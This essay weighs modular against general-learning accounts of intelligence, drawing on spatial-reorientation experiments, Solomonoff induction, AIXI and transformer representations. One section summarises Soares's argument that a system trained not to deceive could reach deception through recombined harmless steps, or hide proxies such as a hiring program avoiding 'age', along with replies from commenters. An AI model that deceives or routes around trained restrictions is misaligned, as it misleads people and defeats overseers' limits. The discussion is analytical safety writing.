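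Samuels has a reply to this argument too. A process can have access to everything and still be tractable, as long as it does not examine everything. Someone with a library card can borrow any book without reading them all. The need to limit computation is therefore a reason for selective search, which a modular system can provide and an unmodular one might too.

There is little direct evidence for modules in reasoning. People who do well at one kind of reasoning tend to do well at others, which suggests common machinery. Defenders of modules answer that modules may share parts. That could be true, but modules that share parts and have access to each other's information are hard to distinguish from a general system with some specialised routines.

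### How separate parts could combine what they know

Fodor also raised what he called the input problem. If the mind consists only of specialised parts, something has to send each piece of information to the right part, and that dispatcher must handle every subject. Clark Barrett replied that no dispatcher is needed. The parts could put their results in a common pool, where each part picks up whatever fits its template, much as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules.

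Barrett's pool resembles Soar's working memory and has the same weakness. A chemistry specialist with a template for acids will not respond to the word "vinegar" unless another part has already posted that vinegar is an acid.

A second difficulty remains even if every specialist responds. The thought that this vinegar will react with the bleach in that drain belongs partly to chemistry and partly to housekeeping, so it is unclear which specialist could represent it. Carruthers's answer is that language combines the two parts, since it has words for every domain and a grammar that joins them regardless of subject. In a related view, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants and other animals share a few "core knowledge systems", each limited to certain things and purposes. Spelke (2000) suggests that people are flexible because they can combine what these systems represent. If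 they use language to do this, they should be unable to do it while their language faculty is occupied with another task.

### The room with one blue wall

In a rectangular room, if one corner has a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right, so does the corner diagonally opposite. In 1986 Ken Cheng used this symmetry to test rats. He let each rat find food in one corner of a rectangular box, then removed the rat, disoriented it and put it in an identical box. The rats went to the correct corner and the opposite one about equally often, although smells and markings distinguished the two. Cheng concluded that rats recover their bearings through an encapsulated "geometric module", which uses only the shape of a space.

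Linda Hermer and Spelke later found the same pattern in children aged 18 to 24 months, in a small room with one blue wall. Adults went to the correct corner by combining shape ("a short wall on the right") with colour ("the blue one").

Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, tried to find out what adults do differently. They tested 16 students in a white chamber of about 1.9 by 1.2 metres, with blue cloth over one short wall. An experimenter hid keys in a corner. The student turned round at least ten times with eyes closed, then opened them and pointed to where they thought the keys were. When students had no other task, they usually chose correctly. When they had to repeat a recording of newspaper articles aloud as they heard it, they divided their choices between the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, as the rats had.

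Any hard task might have had this effect, so another 16 students clapped back a rhythm that changed every eight beats. They did worse than in silence but still favoured the correct corner. The rhythm task did not seem to be easier than repeating speech. When 15 other students searched a screen for an L among Ts, tapping or chanting a rhythm interfered with the search at least as much as repeating speech did.

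Two further experiments tested whether the students repeating speech had missed the colour. In one, the experimenters hid a sticker directly behind the blue or the white short wall, then carried both walls out of the room while the student's eyes were shut. Eleven of 12 students, still repeating speech, chose the wall of the right colour. In the other, the experimenters hid the sticker at the left or right end of one of the walls. Students repeating speech tended to remember which end but chose equally between the colours. They had both pieces of information but failed to combine them.

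Repeating speech reduced the use of shape alone by 2% and of colour alone by at most 8%. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues therefore predicted that it would reduce correct choices by about 10% if it did not affect people's ability to combine the two. The actual drop was much larger, so they concluded that adults join the two kinds of information through language, by forming phrases like "left of the blue wall". Earlier work by Hermer-Vazquez supported this. Children aged five to seven who used "left" and "right" in their own speech were more likely to find the object, and neither age nor nonverbal IQ explained the difference.

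### Larger rooms and speechless animals

The result has not held up well. In *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, Ratliff and Newcombe (2005) repeated the first experiment with 19 students. As in the original, they told the students only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. Repeating speech lowered the average number of correct choices from 3.32 to 2.68 out of four. Someone relying on shape alone would get about two. Another 19 students, who were told in advance exactly what the task was and had a practice trial, averaged 3.74 in silence and 3.48 while repeating speech, a difference that was not statistically significant.

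Clapping a rhythm may also have been the wrong comparison, because it makes little demand on spatial thinking. Ratliff and Newcombe asked a third group to picture a block letter and classify its corners one by one. This disrupted their search even more than repeating speech did, although they answered only "yes" or "no". A 2008 follow-up, *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?*, found that neither task stopped people from using the coloured wall in a larger room. Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues (2007), in *Spatial reorientation*, also found no disruption from repeating speech in a large square room. In *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, repeating nonsense syllables had much the same effect as repeating meaningful prose, which is hard to explain if repeating speech disrupts search by preventing people from forming phrases.

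Evidence from children and animals is a bigger problem for the theory. Twyman, Nardi and Newcombe (2013), in *Two Fields Are Better Than One*, review experiments in which 18-month-olds, who do not yet use "left" and "right", used a coloured wall to find the correct corner once the room was somewhat larger. Chicks, pigeons, monkeys, fish, mice and ants have also used such features. Defenders of the language account point out that most animals need long training, whereas human adults solve the problem at once. This is a fair objection to the animal studies, but it does not explain the toddlers' success.

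Two studies of people with little language provide similar evidence. Patients with global aphasia, a severe loss of language, did as well as other adults, though they had spoken for years before the loss. Deaf Nicaraguans who grew up before their community had a structured sign language did less well than a later group who had one, but the earlier group still chose the correct corner 67.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. The earlier group also did worse on a task that did not involve disorientation, so their difficulty may not have been specific to combining cues.

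Spelke and her colleagues argue in defence that toddlers and animals may use shape to get their bearings, which leaves two candidate corners, and then head for the one with the right colour. They would then be using the wall as a beacon, without combining the two cues. In a round room with one red cylinder and two identical blue boxes, children found a toy hidden in the cylinder almost every time. But when the toy was in a blue box, they searched the two boxes equally, even though they could have used the cylinder's position to tell them apart. Twyman and colleagues do not find this result decisive, because the objects were small, close together and visibly movable, and so poor guides to direction.

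The main rival theory, which Lee and Spelke (2010) set out alongside their own, is adaptive combination. Under this theory, the mind uses every available cue and gives more weight to those that are conspicuous and have proved reliable. A distant wall is a better guide to direction than one within arm's reach, which would explain why the size of the room matters.

This evidence suggests that language helps people combine shape and colour, but that they can do it without language. People who were told in advance what they would need could combine the cues even while repeating speech. In all these experiments, however, both cues are visible and concern where something is. An animal's ability to use a wall's shape and colour together does not show that it could connect a chemistry lesson with a drain. Language may matter more for that kind of connection, since hardly anyone learns about chlorine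 by seeing it form.

### Yudkowsky's levels

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a different way to join the parts in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, an essay he published in 2007. He thought that AI researchers suffered from physics envy, meaning that they kept looking for one simple principle behind intelligence. Drawing on Cosmides and Tooby, he described general intelligence as a system of many interdependent subsystems, each specialised internally, which he arranged in five levels:

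1. Code is the lowest level, the program of an AI or the neural wiring of a brain.
2. Sensory modalities, such as vision, turn raw data into features and objects. They also produce mental imagery.
3. Concepts are patterns that a mind abstracts from experience and can reuse.
4. Thoughts are structures of concepts that a mind assembles for one occasion.
5. Deliberation consists of sequences of thoughts that explain, predict or plan.

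His example of combination is a triangular light bulb, which few people have ever seen. Someone who reads the phrase can picture a bulb and then make it triangular. The two concepts don't need a rule to connect them because both can act on the same mental image, which has the role that Carruthers gives to language.

This account allows far more interaction between parts than Fodor's does. Concepts depend on the modalities from which a mind abstracts them, and imagery in those modalities depends on the concepts that shape it. This would make the parts useful to one another but hard to test separately, a difficulty Goertzel and Monroe also concede for cognitive synergy. Yudkowsky's essay presents a theoretical design and describes no working system. His example also suits imagery unusually well, whereas the danger in the drain depends on a chemical property of vinegar that isn't visible. A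 mental picture of the liquids would therefore contain no warning unless the man already knew to add it.

### LeCun and Hassabis

A public argument in December 2025 revived the question of whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said in a podcast that the term "general intelligence" makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. People play chess badly compared with machines, for example, because they lack the memory and speed to explore many lines of play, he said.

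Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in what it is learning. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so their architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game.

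In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues took the argument further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they doubt, limits on memory, time and attention mean people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel that their intelligence is general, they write, because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. On this view, even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

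Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that finite systems specialise, and both admire how well people adapt. Hassabis's theoretical generality is the computational universality that Anderson and Lebiere found rather vacuous as a goal for theories of the mind, and it does not help a man who has to remember about chlorine before he pours. But LeCun's standard is too demanding to be useful. If every possible function counts as a task, most tasks have no pattern that anyone could learn or would want to. A mind could fail at nearly all of those and still connect every fact that mattered to it.

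### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Both sides appeal to a result that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Take a finite set of inputs X and a finite set of outputs Y, and consider every possible function f from X to Y. Let a and b be any two search algorithms that choose inputs one at a time, see the outputs and never try the same input twice. For any number of trials m and any sequence of outputs d,

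Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

If every function counts equally, the two algorithms are equally likely to produce any given sequence of results, so no measure of success based only on those results can rank one above the other. Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning in 1996. When all possible functions are weighted equally, every learner has the same average error rate on cases outside its training data.

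A small example is enough to check the learning version. A learner has to work out which of four acidic products (vinegar, toilet cleaner, rust remover and lemon juice) release chlorine when mixed with bleach. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers. If the learner finds out that the first three do, two sets remain, which differ only on lemon juice. If all 16 were equally likely to begin with, these two are still equally likely, so a learner who expects the pattern to continue does no better than one who expects it to break.

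Now suppose there is an even chance that the world is regular, so that all four products behave alike (all releasing chlorine or none, with equal probability). Otherwise, all 16 sets are equally likely, as before. Three positive results have a probability of 1/2 in a regular world and 1/8 in an irregular one, so they raise the probability that the world is regular from 50% to 80%. The chance that lemon juice also releases chlorine is then

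0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The learner that expects the pattern to continue is now right 90% of the time, and the one that expects it to break is right only 10% of the time. The two still do equally well on average across all logically possible worlds, but a learner only has to do well in the world it is in.

The theorem therefore implies that every successful learner relies on assumptions about its problems, and that no learner is best at everything. It does not determine how broad those assumptions can be. The assumption that similar things behave similarly, for example, works in chemistry, cooking and many other fields. The theorem does not favour specialists either, since even a chemistry program does no better than chance when every function counts equally. A specialist does well where its assumptions fit the problem, but so does a broad learner whose assumptions also fit.

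Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy, arguing that a system that divides a finite amount among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a separate argument, because the theorem doesn't involve resources and would hold even for learners with unlimited computing power. The energy argument also assumes that each task needs its own share. If chemistry and cooking have principles in common, learning one means learning part of the other. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share structure and hurt when they compete for capacity. Experiments are needed to show how often each happens.

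### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) in place of general intelligence. An SAI system would be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills. They recommend learning from unlabelled data and using world models, which predict the consequences of actions, but do not insist on any one architecture.

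They reject existing definitions of general intelligence as unattainable, inconsistent or impossible to assess. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, uses a well-educated adult as its standard, which they argue cannot be general because people are not general. Yet SAI is at least as ambitious as the definitions it replaces, and it resembles Wang and Goertzel's description of a system that could solve any problem given proper experience. It differs most clearly in emphasising speed and including only useful tasks, but the paper does not define "useful", which matters when comparing systems. If one system learns laboratory skills in an hour and household skills in a week, and another does the reverse, we cannot say which is more adaptable without deciding which skills count for more.

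The paper's case for specialisation is stronger for performance on a single task. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made dramatic progress because its designers aimed at that one problem. The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. This is sensible, since neither job depends on knowing about the other. The drain problem, however, requires knowledge of both chemistry and cleaning. A specialist in each could get full marks in their own subject, but the man could still gas himself if he consulted only the cleaning specialist.

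Goldfeder and colleagues want engineers to design the coordination between specialists when a task needs several of them, instead of assuming that it will happen. But that brings back the input problem, since someone has to foresee which specialists should exchange information, or build a part that can determine this.

Supporters of specialised parts also cite language models that send each input through only some of their internal parts, known as experts, as evidence that breadth requires specialisation. The example is ambiguous. Engineers decide to include experts and a router to choose among them, but they usually train the experts and router together as one network, so a single learning process both produces the specialists and learns when to use each one.

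## The case for one general learning process

If training can produce both the experts and the router that chooses among them, perhaps it can produce everything else a flexible reasoner needs. According to this third view, a learner that studies enough chemistry and cleaning will discover that they involve the same acids, because knowing this helps it make predictions about both, so nobody has to design the connection.

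### The ideal learner

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out the extreme version of this idea in the early 1960s. His learner predicts how a sequence of symbols will continue, and the sequence can encode anything the learner has observed. It considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, and weights each one by 2 to the minus its length in bits. The total weight behind a sequence x is

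M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−|p|)

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the program's length. Solomonoff counts programs so that the total never exceeds 1. To predict the next symbol, the learner compares the weights of the possible continuations.

Suppose the learner has records of 20 acidic products, each marked with a 1 because it released chlorine when mixed with bleach. If the program "print 1 forever" takes 10 bits and "print twenty 1s, then 0 forever" takes 20, the first has 1,024 times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs, the learner would be 99.9% confident that the next acid releases chlorine too. It does better than the no-free-lunch theorem seems to allow only because it assumes that shorter programs are more likely, an assumption that isn't specific to any subject.

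The same weighting favours programs that connect subjects. Suppose a rule about acids takes 50 bits to write and a reference to the rule takes 10. A program that models chemistry lessons and kitchens separately has to include the rule twice, which takes 100 bits. A program that stores the rule once and refers to it from both places takes 70 bits. Because it is 30 bits shorter, it gets about a billion times the weight of the first program. Solomonoff's learner therefore integrates domains without a dedicated component, provided that the domains have something in common.

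There is also a limit on how wrong it can be. If a program of K bits generates the sequence, M gives every beginning of that sequence a weight of at least 2^(−K). This weight is at most the product of the probabilities that the learner gave to each symbol that actually came next. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that 1 − a is never more than −ln a, gives

Σ_t (1 − M(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))) ≤ K ln 2

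If a 1,000-bit program could generate everything the learner observes, the probability that the learner fails to assign to the actual next observation, summed over all steps, is less than 694, however long the learner runs. The bound is the same whether the observations come from kitchens or chess games. Program length depends on the programming language, but changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator. That constant matters little over a long history, but it might matter when the learner has seen only a single event.

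In 2000, Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an agent, AIXI, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. At step k it picks

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) Σ_q 2^(−|q|)

Each e is an observation together with its reward r, and m is the last step the agent plans for. The innermost sum covers every program q that would output e_1 to e_m in response to the actions a_1 to a_m. AIXI weights every computable world that fits its history, adds up the rewards along each possible future, and assumes it will choose the best action at every later step.

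If AIXI had observed both the chemistry lesson and someone bleaching the drain, it would not need to retrieve the fact about chlorine, because it uses its whole history in every decision. This avoids the relevance problem, but AIXI is uncomputable, since no procedure can decide in general whether a program will ever produce the required output. Limiting the length and running time of programs makes the calculation possible but far too slow. Testing every 100-bit program, each about as long as a dozen characters of text, would take about 40 trillion years at a billion programs a second. AIXI shows that one principle can integrate every domain given unlimited computation, but it does not show how much computation a learner with limited resources would need for this.

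### The brain as a general learner

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) argues that brains are general learners, even though they have limited resources. He regards AIXI as one way to formalise general learning, although "as dumb as a rock" in practice. His universal learning machine starts with a weighting over possible models of the world, an initial set of goals and a learning algorithm, and acquires nearly everything else from experience.

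Cannell presents the general learning process as almost the opposite of the evolved modules that Cosmides and Tooby describe. In his view, people are born with the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout of the brain and a small library of simple circuits, and they learn every significant mental procedure. One of his arguments is that the genome is too small to specify much more. It has about three billion base pairs, or at most six billion bits, while he puts the number of connections in the brain at about 100 trillion. That is less than one bit for every 16,000 connections. The genome therefore cannot list the connections individually, but it could still contain compact rules for building specialised circuits, which weakens the argument.

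Cannell's experimental evidence is better. In a 2000 study, Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than with normal visual cortex. Cannell also cites research in which people learned to interpret signals delivered to the tongue. This research led to a device that gives blind people a primitive kind of sight. Brain scans show that blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening for the echoes process those echoes largely in "visual" cortex.

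A critic commenting on the essay listed several facts that seem to favour innate modules. The same brain regions do the same jobs in different people, and to a large extent in different species. Damage to one region can cause a specific and lasting disability, such as an inability to recognise faces. Many newborn mammals can perform complex behaviour almost immediately. The critic suggested that general learning might be an inefficient fallback for when the specialised parts fail, and that the rewired animals might have been routing signals to their intact visual regions.

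Cannell replied that researchers had recorded directly from the rewired ferret cortex and found it processing visual signals. He attributed the consistent layout to location, arguing that visual cortex becomes visual because it is closest to the input from the eyes. He also argued that brain damage destroys whatever the damaged tissue has learned to do, and that many patients recover functions as other regions take them over. These are good replies, but the critic's fallback theory would also predict slow and partial recovery. Newborn animals are harder for Cannell to explain. His small library of innate circuits could account for a simple fear response, but not for a foal that stands and walks within hours of birth.

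The ferret experiments show that experience can determine what a patch of sensory cortex does. Cannell called this evidence decisive against evolved modularity, at least for the cortex. But sight and hearing pose similar problems, since both require the brain to find patterns in signals from an orderly sheet of receptors. The experiments do not show that the same patch could have learned a very different kind of task, such as planning a meal.

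A general learner may build modules for itself, so finding modules in an adult brain does not settle the dispute either. Skilled readers have a brain region that responds strongly to written words, in much the same place in each person. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a reading module, so readers must acquire this specialisation by learning. To distinguish innate modules from learned ones, researchers need to know what exists before experience and what changes when the experience changes.

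Even if Cannell is right about the brain, one learning process could store chemistry in one place and housekeeping in another, and never connect them. Proponents of the general-learning view also need a reason to expect the process to store what it learns in a form it can use across subjects.

### How a transformer could combine subjects

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, offers a possible reason. It represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. No layer replaces the list. Each one reads it and adds something to it, so later layers can use what any earlier layer has contributed. Researchers call this shared channel the residual stream. Leaving out some scaling steps, a layer changes the list h_i at position i in two stages:

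h_i ← h_i + Σ_j a_ij W h_j

h_i ← h_i + f(h_i)

The first stage is attention, which brings in information from other positions. The number a_ij determines how much information position i receives from position j, and it depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j. W determines which information attention copies. The second stage, f, is a small network that processes each position separately.

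Suppose a user writes, "I bleached the drain ten minutes ago. Can I pour vinegar down it?" A model could get to the right answer like this:

1. An early layer adds "acid" to the list at "vinegar".
2. Attention copies "bleach in the drain" from the first sentence to a later position, along with "acid".
3. A later layer that responds to bleach and acid together adds "toxic gas".
4. The final layers turn this into a warning.

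This example illustrates what the design allows and is not a trace of a real model. The stream does much the same job as Soar's working memory, but information moves through it in only one direction and through a fixed number of layers. If the model identifies vinegar as an acid only after the layer that would have combined acid with bleach, it cannot return to that layer, but it can write down an intermediate step and start again from there.

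Training provides the motive for sharing. At each step, it adjusts the weights W in proportion to the combined gradient of the errors L_d from every domain d in the data:

ΔW = −η Σ_d ∂L_d/∂W

where η sets the size of the step. If a feature for acidity helps to predict chemistry papers, recipes and cleaning labels, all three push the same weights in the same direction. A feature that helps with only one of them gets a weaker push. A network with limited room also has an incentive to use one feature for many purposes.

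This incentive is weaker than the one in Solomonoff's learner, which halves the weight it gives a program for every unnecessary bit. The standard training objective penalises only wrong predictions. If a network has room for two representations of acids and both work, the objective does not require it to merge them.

### Two ways to draw a skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that networks often store several disconnected versions of one idea. They call the result a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" refers to the disconnected versions, and "entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. For example, a network might have one version of "acid" for exam questions and another for recipes, so that correcting the first would leave the second unchanged. The ideal is a unified factored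 representation, in which the network stores each idea once and independent ideas don't affect each other.

Their main evidence comes from very small networks that draw pictures. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running it for every point produces a picture. Plotting a single neuron's activity in the same way shows what that neuron contributes.

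One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose which ones to breed. The site then made altered copies of the networks that drew the chosen pictures. Kumar and colleagues took a network with an equivalent layout, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. The trained network has no such symmetry in any of its 12 inner layers, only in the final output.

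The team then varied individual weights, which could open the skull's mouth or make it wink in the bred network but produced meaningless distortions in the trained one. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples they displayed, but also published the complete set. They found the same contrast in two other pictures and checked that it was not just an effect of looking at neurons one by one.

They think the order of learning explains much of the difference. Picbreeder's visitors had found a symmetrical pattern long before anyone bred a skull from it, so the skull inherited its symmetry. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. It may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough, and then never merge the two.

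The skull experiment is a poor test of the claim that varied data produce integration, because its data were a single picture. A network that only has to draw one skull gains little from learning that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues raise this point and ask what would happen with two skulls, or with trillions. The bred network also had an advantage, since visitors could keep choosing pictures that had interesting offspring. Still, the experiment shows that two networks can behave identically and yet differ in how easily anyone can adapt them, which no test of their current answers could reveal.

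It also exposes a gap in the argument from program length. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest description of a skull need not include a separate control for the jaw. A learner could therefore compress everything it has seen and still lack the parts it needs to imagine something new.

### Whether scale repairs the damage

For large models, the evidence is indirect. When Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, it correctly answered nine in all three trials. When they changed the objects to three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. GPT-4 got such questions right. Its training may have merged several makeshift methods into one, or it may still use separate methods but have seen so many examples that they no longer gave noticeably different answers.

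In a later example from Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence, which they take as a hint of fracture. But the second task may simply be harder, because words in a sentence constrain each other grammatically, unlike numbers in a list. They also cite work showing that networks play Othello or do arithmetic using collections of rough rules. Such rules are inelegant, but a network that uses the same ones wherever they apply is not fractured.

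Some findings suggest that scale helps. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) compares two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on problems that require a model to identify an unstated item connecting two facts. The model with 27 billion parameters had a distinct mechanism for this, while the one with 2 billion had only a weak and noisy version. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, note that researchers have found orderly geometric patterns in how language models represent counting, colours and days of the week. But they cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning.

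Sheppard's team, which includes two of the researchers behind the skull experiment, suggests that the amount of data on a topic could explain this mixture. Networks may develop unified representations of topics that appear often in their training data and fractured ones of topics that appear rarely. That would hinder cross-domain reasoning. Many people have written about combining bleach and vinegar, so a model could learn about that combination directly, but a system most needs to combine facts for itself when few people have written about them together, and the hypothesis predicts the most fracture in those cases.

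Sheppard and colleagues also tried to correct the problem during training. They added a second network, an autoencoder, which is trained to compress the first network's internal activity through a narrow bottleneck and then reconstruct it. The first network must solve its task while keeping its activity regular enough for the autoencoder to reconstruct. The autoencoder learns mainly from the most regular activity, so the first network has to make the rest more regular.

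They tested this on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96. The transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Networks often memorise the training half quickly but learn to solve the other half only much later, a delayed improvement called grokking. With weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, the median run needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half. Adding the best version of the autoencoder cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of the eight runs did not reach 99% within the limit of four million steps.

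These effects are large, but the problem is very small and the team chose the settings by trial and error. Still, the results suggest that a learner can benefit from an explicit preference for regularity. The autoencoder provides some of the pressure toward regularity that Solomonoff's weighting applies and ordinary training lacks. This preference is still a design choice, but unlike a chemistry module, it requires no knowledge of the subject.

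The network's layout also seems to matter. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that ordinary gradient descent can find solutions built from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. The study covers simple networks, not transformers. The strongest version of the third view, that varied data and a general learning method are enough whatever the design, therefore has little support so far. This evidence better fits a weaker version, in which designers choose a suitable structure and training objective and the network learns the content.

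### When reasoning steps recombine

If a general learning process succeeds, the flexibility it produces may be difficult to restrict, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He observes that general reasoning consists of steps that are useful in many subjects, such as simplifying a problem, restating it in other terms, solving it there and translating the solution back. If training has taught a system to avoid one kind of thought, the restriction applies to the forms that thought took during training. A system that restates its problem in another form may reach the forbidden conclusion through steps that are each harmless on their own.

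For example, suppose designers train a hiring program never to consider an applicant's age. The program then learns that years since graduation predict the qualities it selects for, and it produces the same shortlist as before without mentioning age in its reasoning.

Soares considers systems that designers have trained not to deceive people. He argues that if deception would help such a system achieve its goals, this is a fact about the world, and a good general reasoner has many ways to discover and exploit it. Designers could prevent this by training the system not to combine ideas in new ways, but that would destroy the ability that made it useful. He sees at least two possible solutions. Designers could build a system whose goals deception would not serve, or they could make sure that it never combines ideas in a way that reveals that deception is useful. He thinks the second would require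 a much deeper understanding of how the system works than people expect.

The argument rests on a story that Soares himself calls unlikely and too specific, and he offers no experiment. It also assumes that reasoning steps transfer freely between subjects, which the fracture hypothesis gives reason to doubt. But fracture would not make restrictions more reliable, because a network with several disconnected versions of an idea might learn to avoid one and keep using the others.

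Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the system in the story uses all its intelligence to pursue its main goal and treats honesty only as a reflex to avoid certain thoughts, which is bound to fail. But if the system also had an equally strong and explicit desire to be honest, it would use the same flexible reasoning to be honest. It could look for subtle ways a plan might mislead someone, and change the plan before acting on it.

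Another commenter expected that a system trained to invent something would treat its aversion to deception as an obstacle to that goal and find a way around it. Byrnes answered that competing goals can remain in a stable balance. Suppose an agent divides its effort between two goals, giving a share s to one and 1 − s to the other, and values the result at

log(s) + log(1 − s)

This is greatest when s is one half and falls without limit as either share approaches zero, so the agent has no reason to abandon either goal. The example shows that such a balance is possible, but not that training would produce it. The commenter replied that inventing a device is a much clearer training target than avoiding deception, so the aversion to deception would probably not survive as a lasting goal. Byrnes accepts that it is still an open question how to give a system a reliable desire for honesty, and that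 simply punishing deception might only teach it to avoid getting caught.

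## Can a network combine facts it learned separately?

The case for a single learning process depends on whether a network can combine facts it learned from different texts. In the drain example, it would have to combine "vinegar is an acid" with "acids release chlorine from bleach", even if no text in its training data mentioned both. Researchers can test this by teaching a model two facts separately and then asking a question that requires both. The results depend heavily on how the model encountered the facts.

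### What the stored facts must be like

In *The Reasoning Error About Reasoning*, Wu (2026) sets out four properties that a system's representations need for it to reason strictly. These representations may be symbols, mental pictures or patterns of activity in a network.

Operability means the system can pick out one part of a stored fact and work on it without disturbing the rest. If "vinegar is an acid" is stored as a single lump, it may resemble other lumps, but the system can't pick out "acid" and look it up elsewhere. Compositionality means the arrangement of the parts affects the meaning, so "the cook poisoned the cleaner" differs from "the cleaner poisoned the cook". A system with both properties can record which item fills which role, which is called variable binding.

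Consistency means that a term keeps its meaning between steps. If "acid" means a corrosive liquid in the chemistry lesson and a sour taste in the kitchen, the inference fails even though each step looks correct. Structural preservation means that the inference preserves the relations between terms. From "all vinegars are acids" and "all acids react with bleach", the system should conclude that all vinegars react with bleach, not that everything that reacts with bleach is a vinegar.

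Wu argues that generalising from examples, drawing analogies and reasoning about causes need these properties only in part, but that deduction needs all four in full. On this view, more statistical learning cannot make a system capable of deduction unless the way it represents things also changes.

The boundary may be less sharp than Wu suggests. A system that keeps a term's meaning stable in 95% of steps will get through a ten-step chain about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 99% of the time. Someone who wants a warning about chlorine needs the system to be reliable but doesn't need a guarantee. Wu also describes the four properties as necessary conditions and allows that a neural network could have them, and experiments can test whether trained networks do.

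### Two tests

One simple test is to ask for a fact backwards. A model that has learned "Russ is married to Hay" may answer "Who is Russ married to?" correctly but fail on "Who is married to Hay?". Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) note in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that it has appeared in models trained on natural text, on large synthetic datasets and on small sets of invented facts.

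Training by next-word prediction makes the failure less surprising. A sentence in which "Russ" comes before "Hay" trains the model to produce "Hay" after "Russ", but not the reverse. The model seems to store a one-way association between the names instead of a relation it can use in both directions. A model trained only on "acetic acid is the main acid in vinegar" might therefore fail to name acetic acid when asked for the main acid in vinegar.

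A two-hop question needs two facts joined by an unstated middle item, called the bridge. "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a standard example, and its bridge is John Lennon. In symbols, the model starts from an item e₁ and has to compute

e₃ = r₂(r₁(e₁))

where r₁ leads from the song to its performer and r₂ from a person to their spouse. "Which gas does bleach give off when it meets vinegar?" has the same form, with "acid" as the bridge. Most experiments require the model to answer immediately, so that it has to find the bridge by latent reasoning.

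The usual measure of failure is the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, calculate it as

gap = 1 − (questions with both facts and the combination right) / (questions with both facts right)

A gap of zero would mean that a model could always combine two facts that it could recall singly.

But a model can answer correctly without combining facts. It might link "spouse" and "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono without identifying Lennon. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, therefore removed questions that a model could still answer when part of the first hop was missing, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This eliminated between 10% and 14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The filter cannot catch cases where the training data already contained the combined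 fact, which only tests with invented facts can rule out.

### The order of the layers

The leading explanation of why models fail is that a transformer cannot return to an earlier layer, so it must look up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. In an example from Balesni and colleagues, the network looks up the performer of *Imagine* in layer 20 and Lennon's spouse in layer 10. By the time it has identified Lennon, it has already passed the layer where it could look up his spouse.

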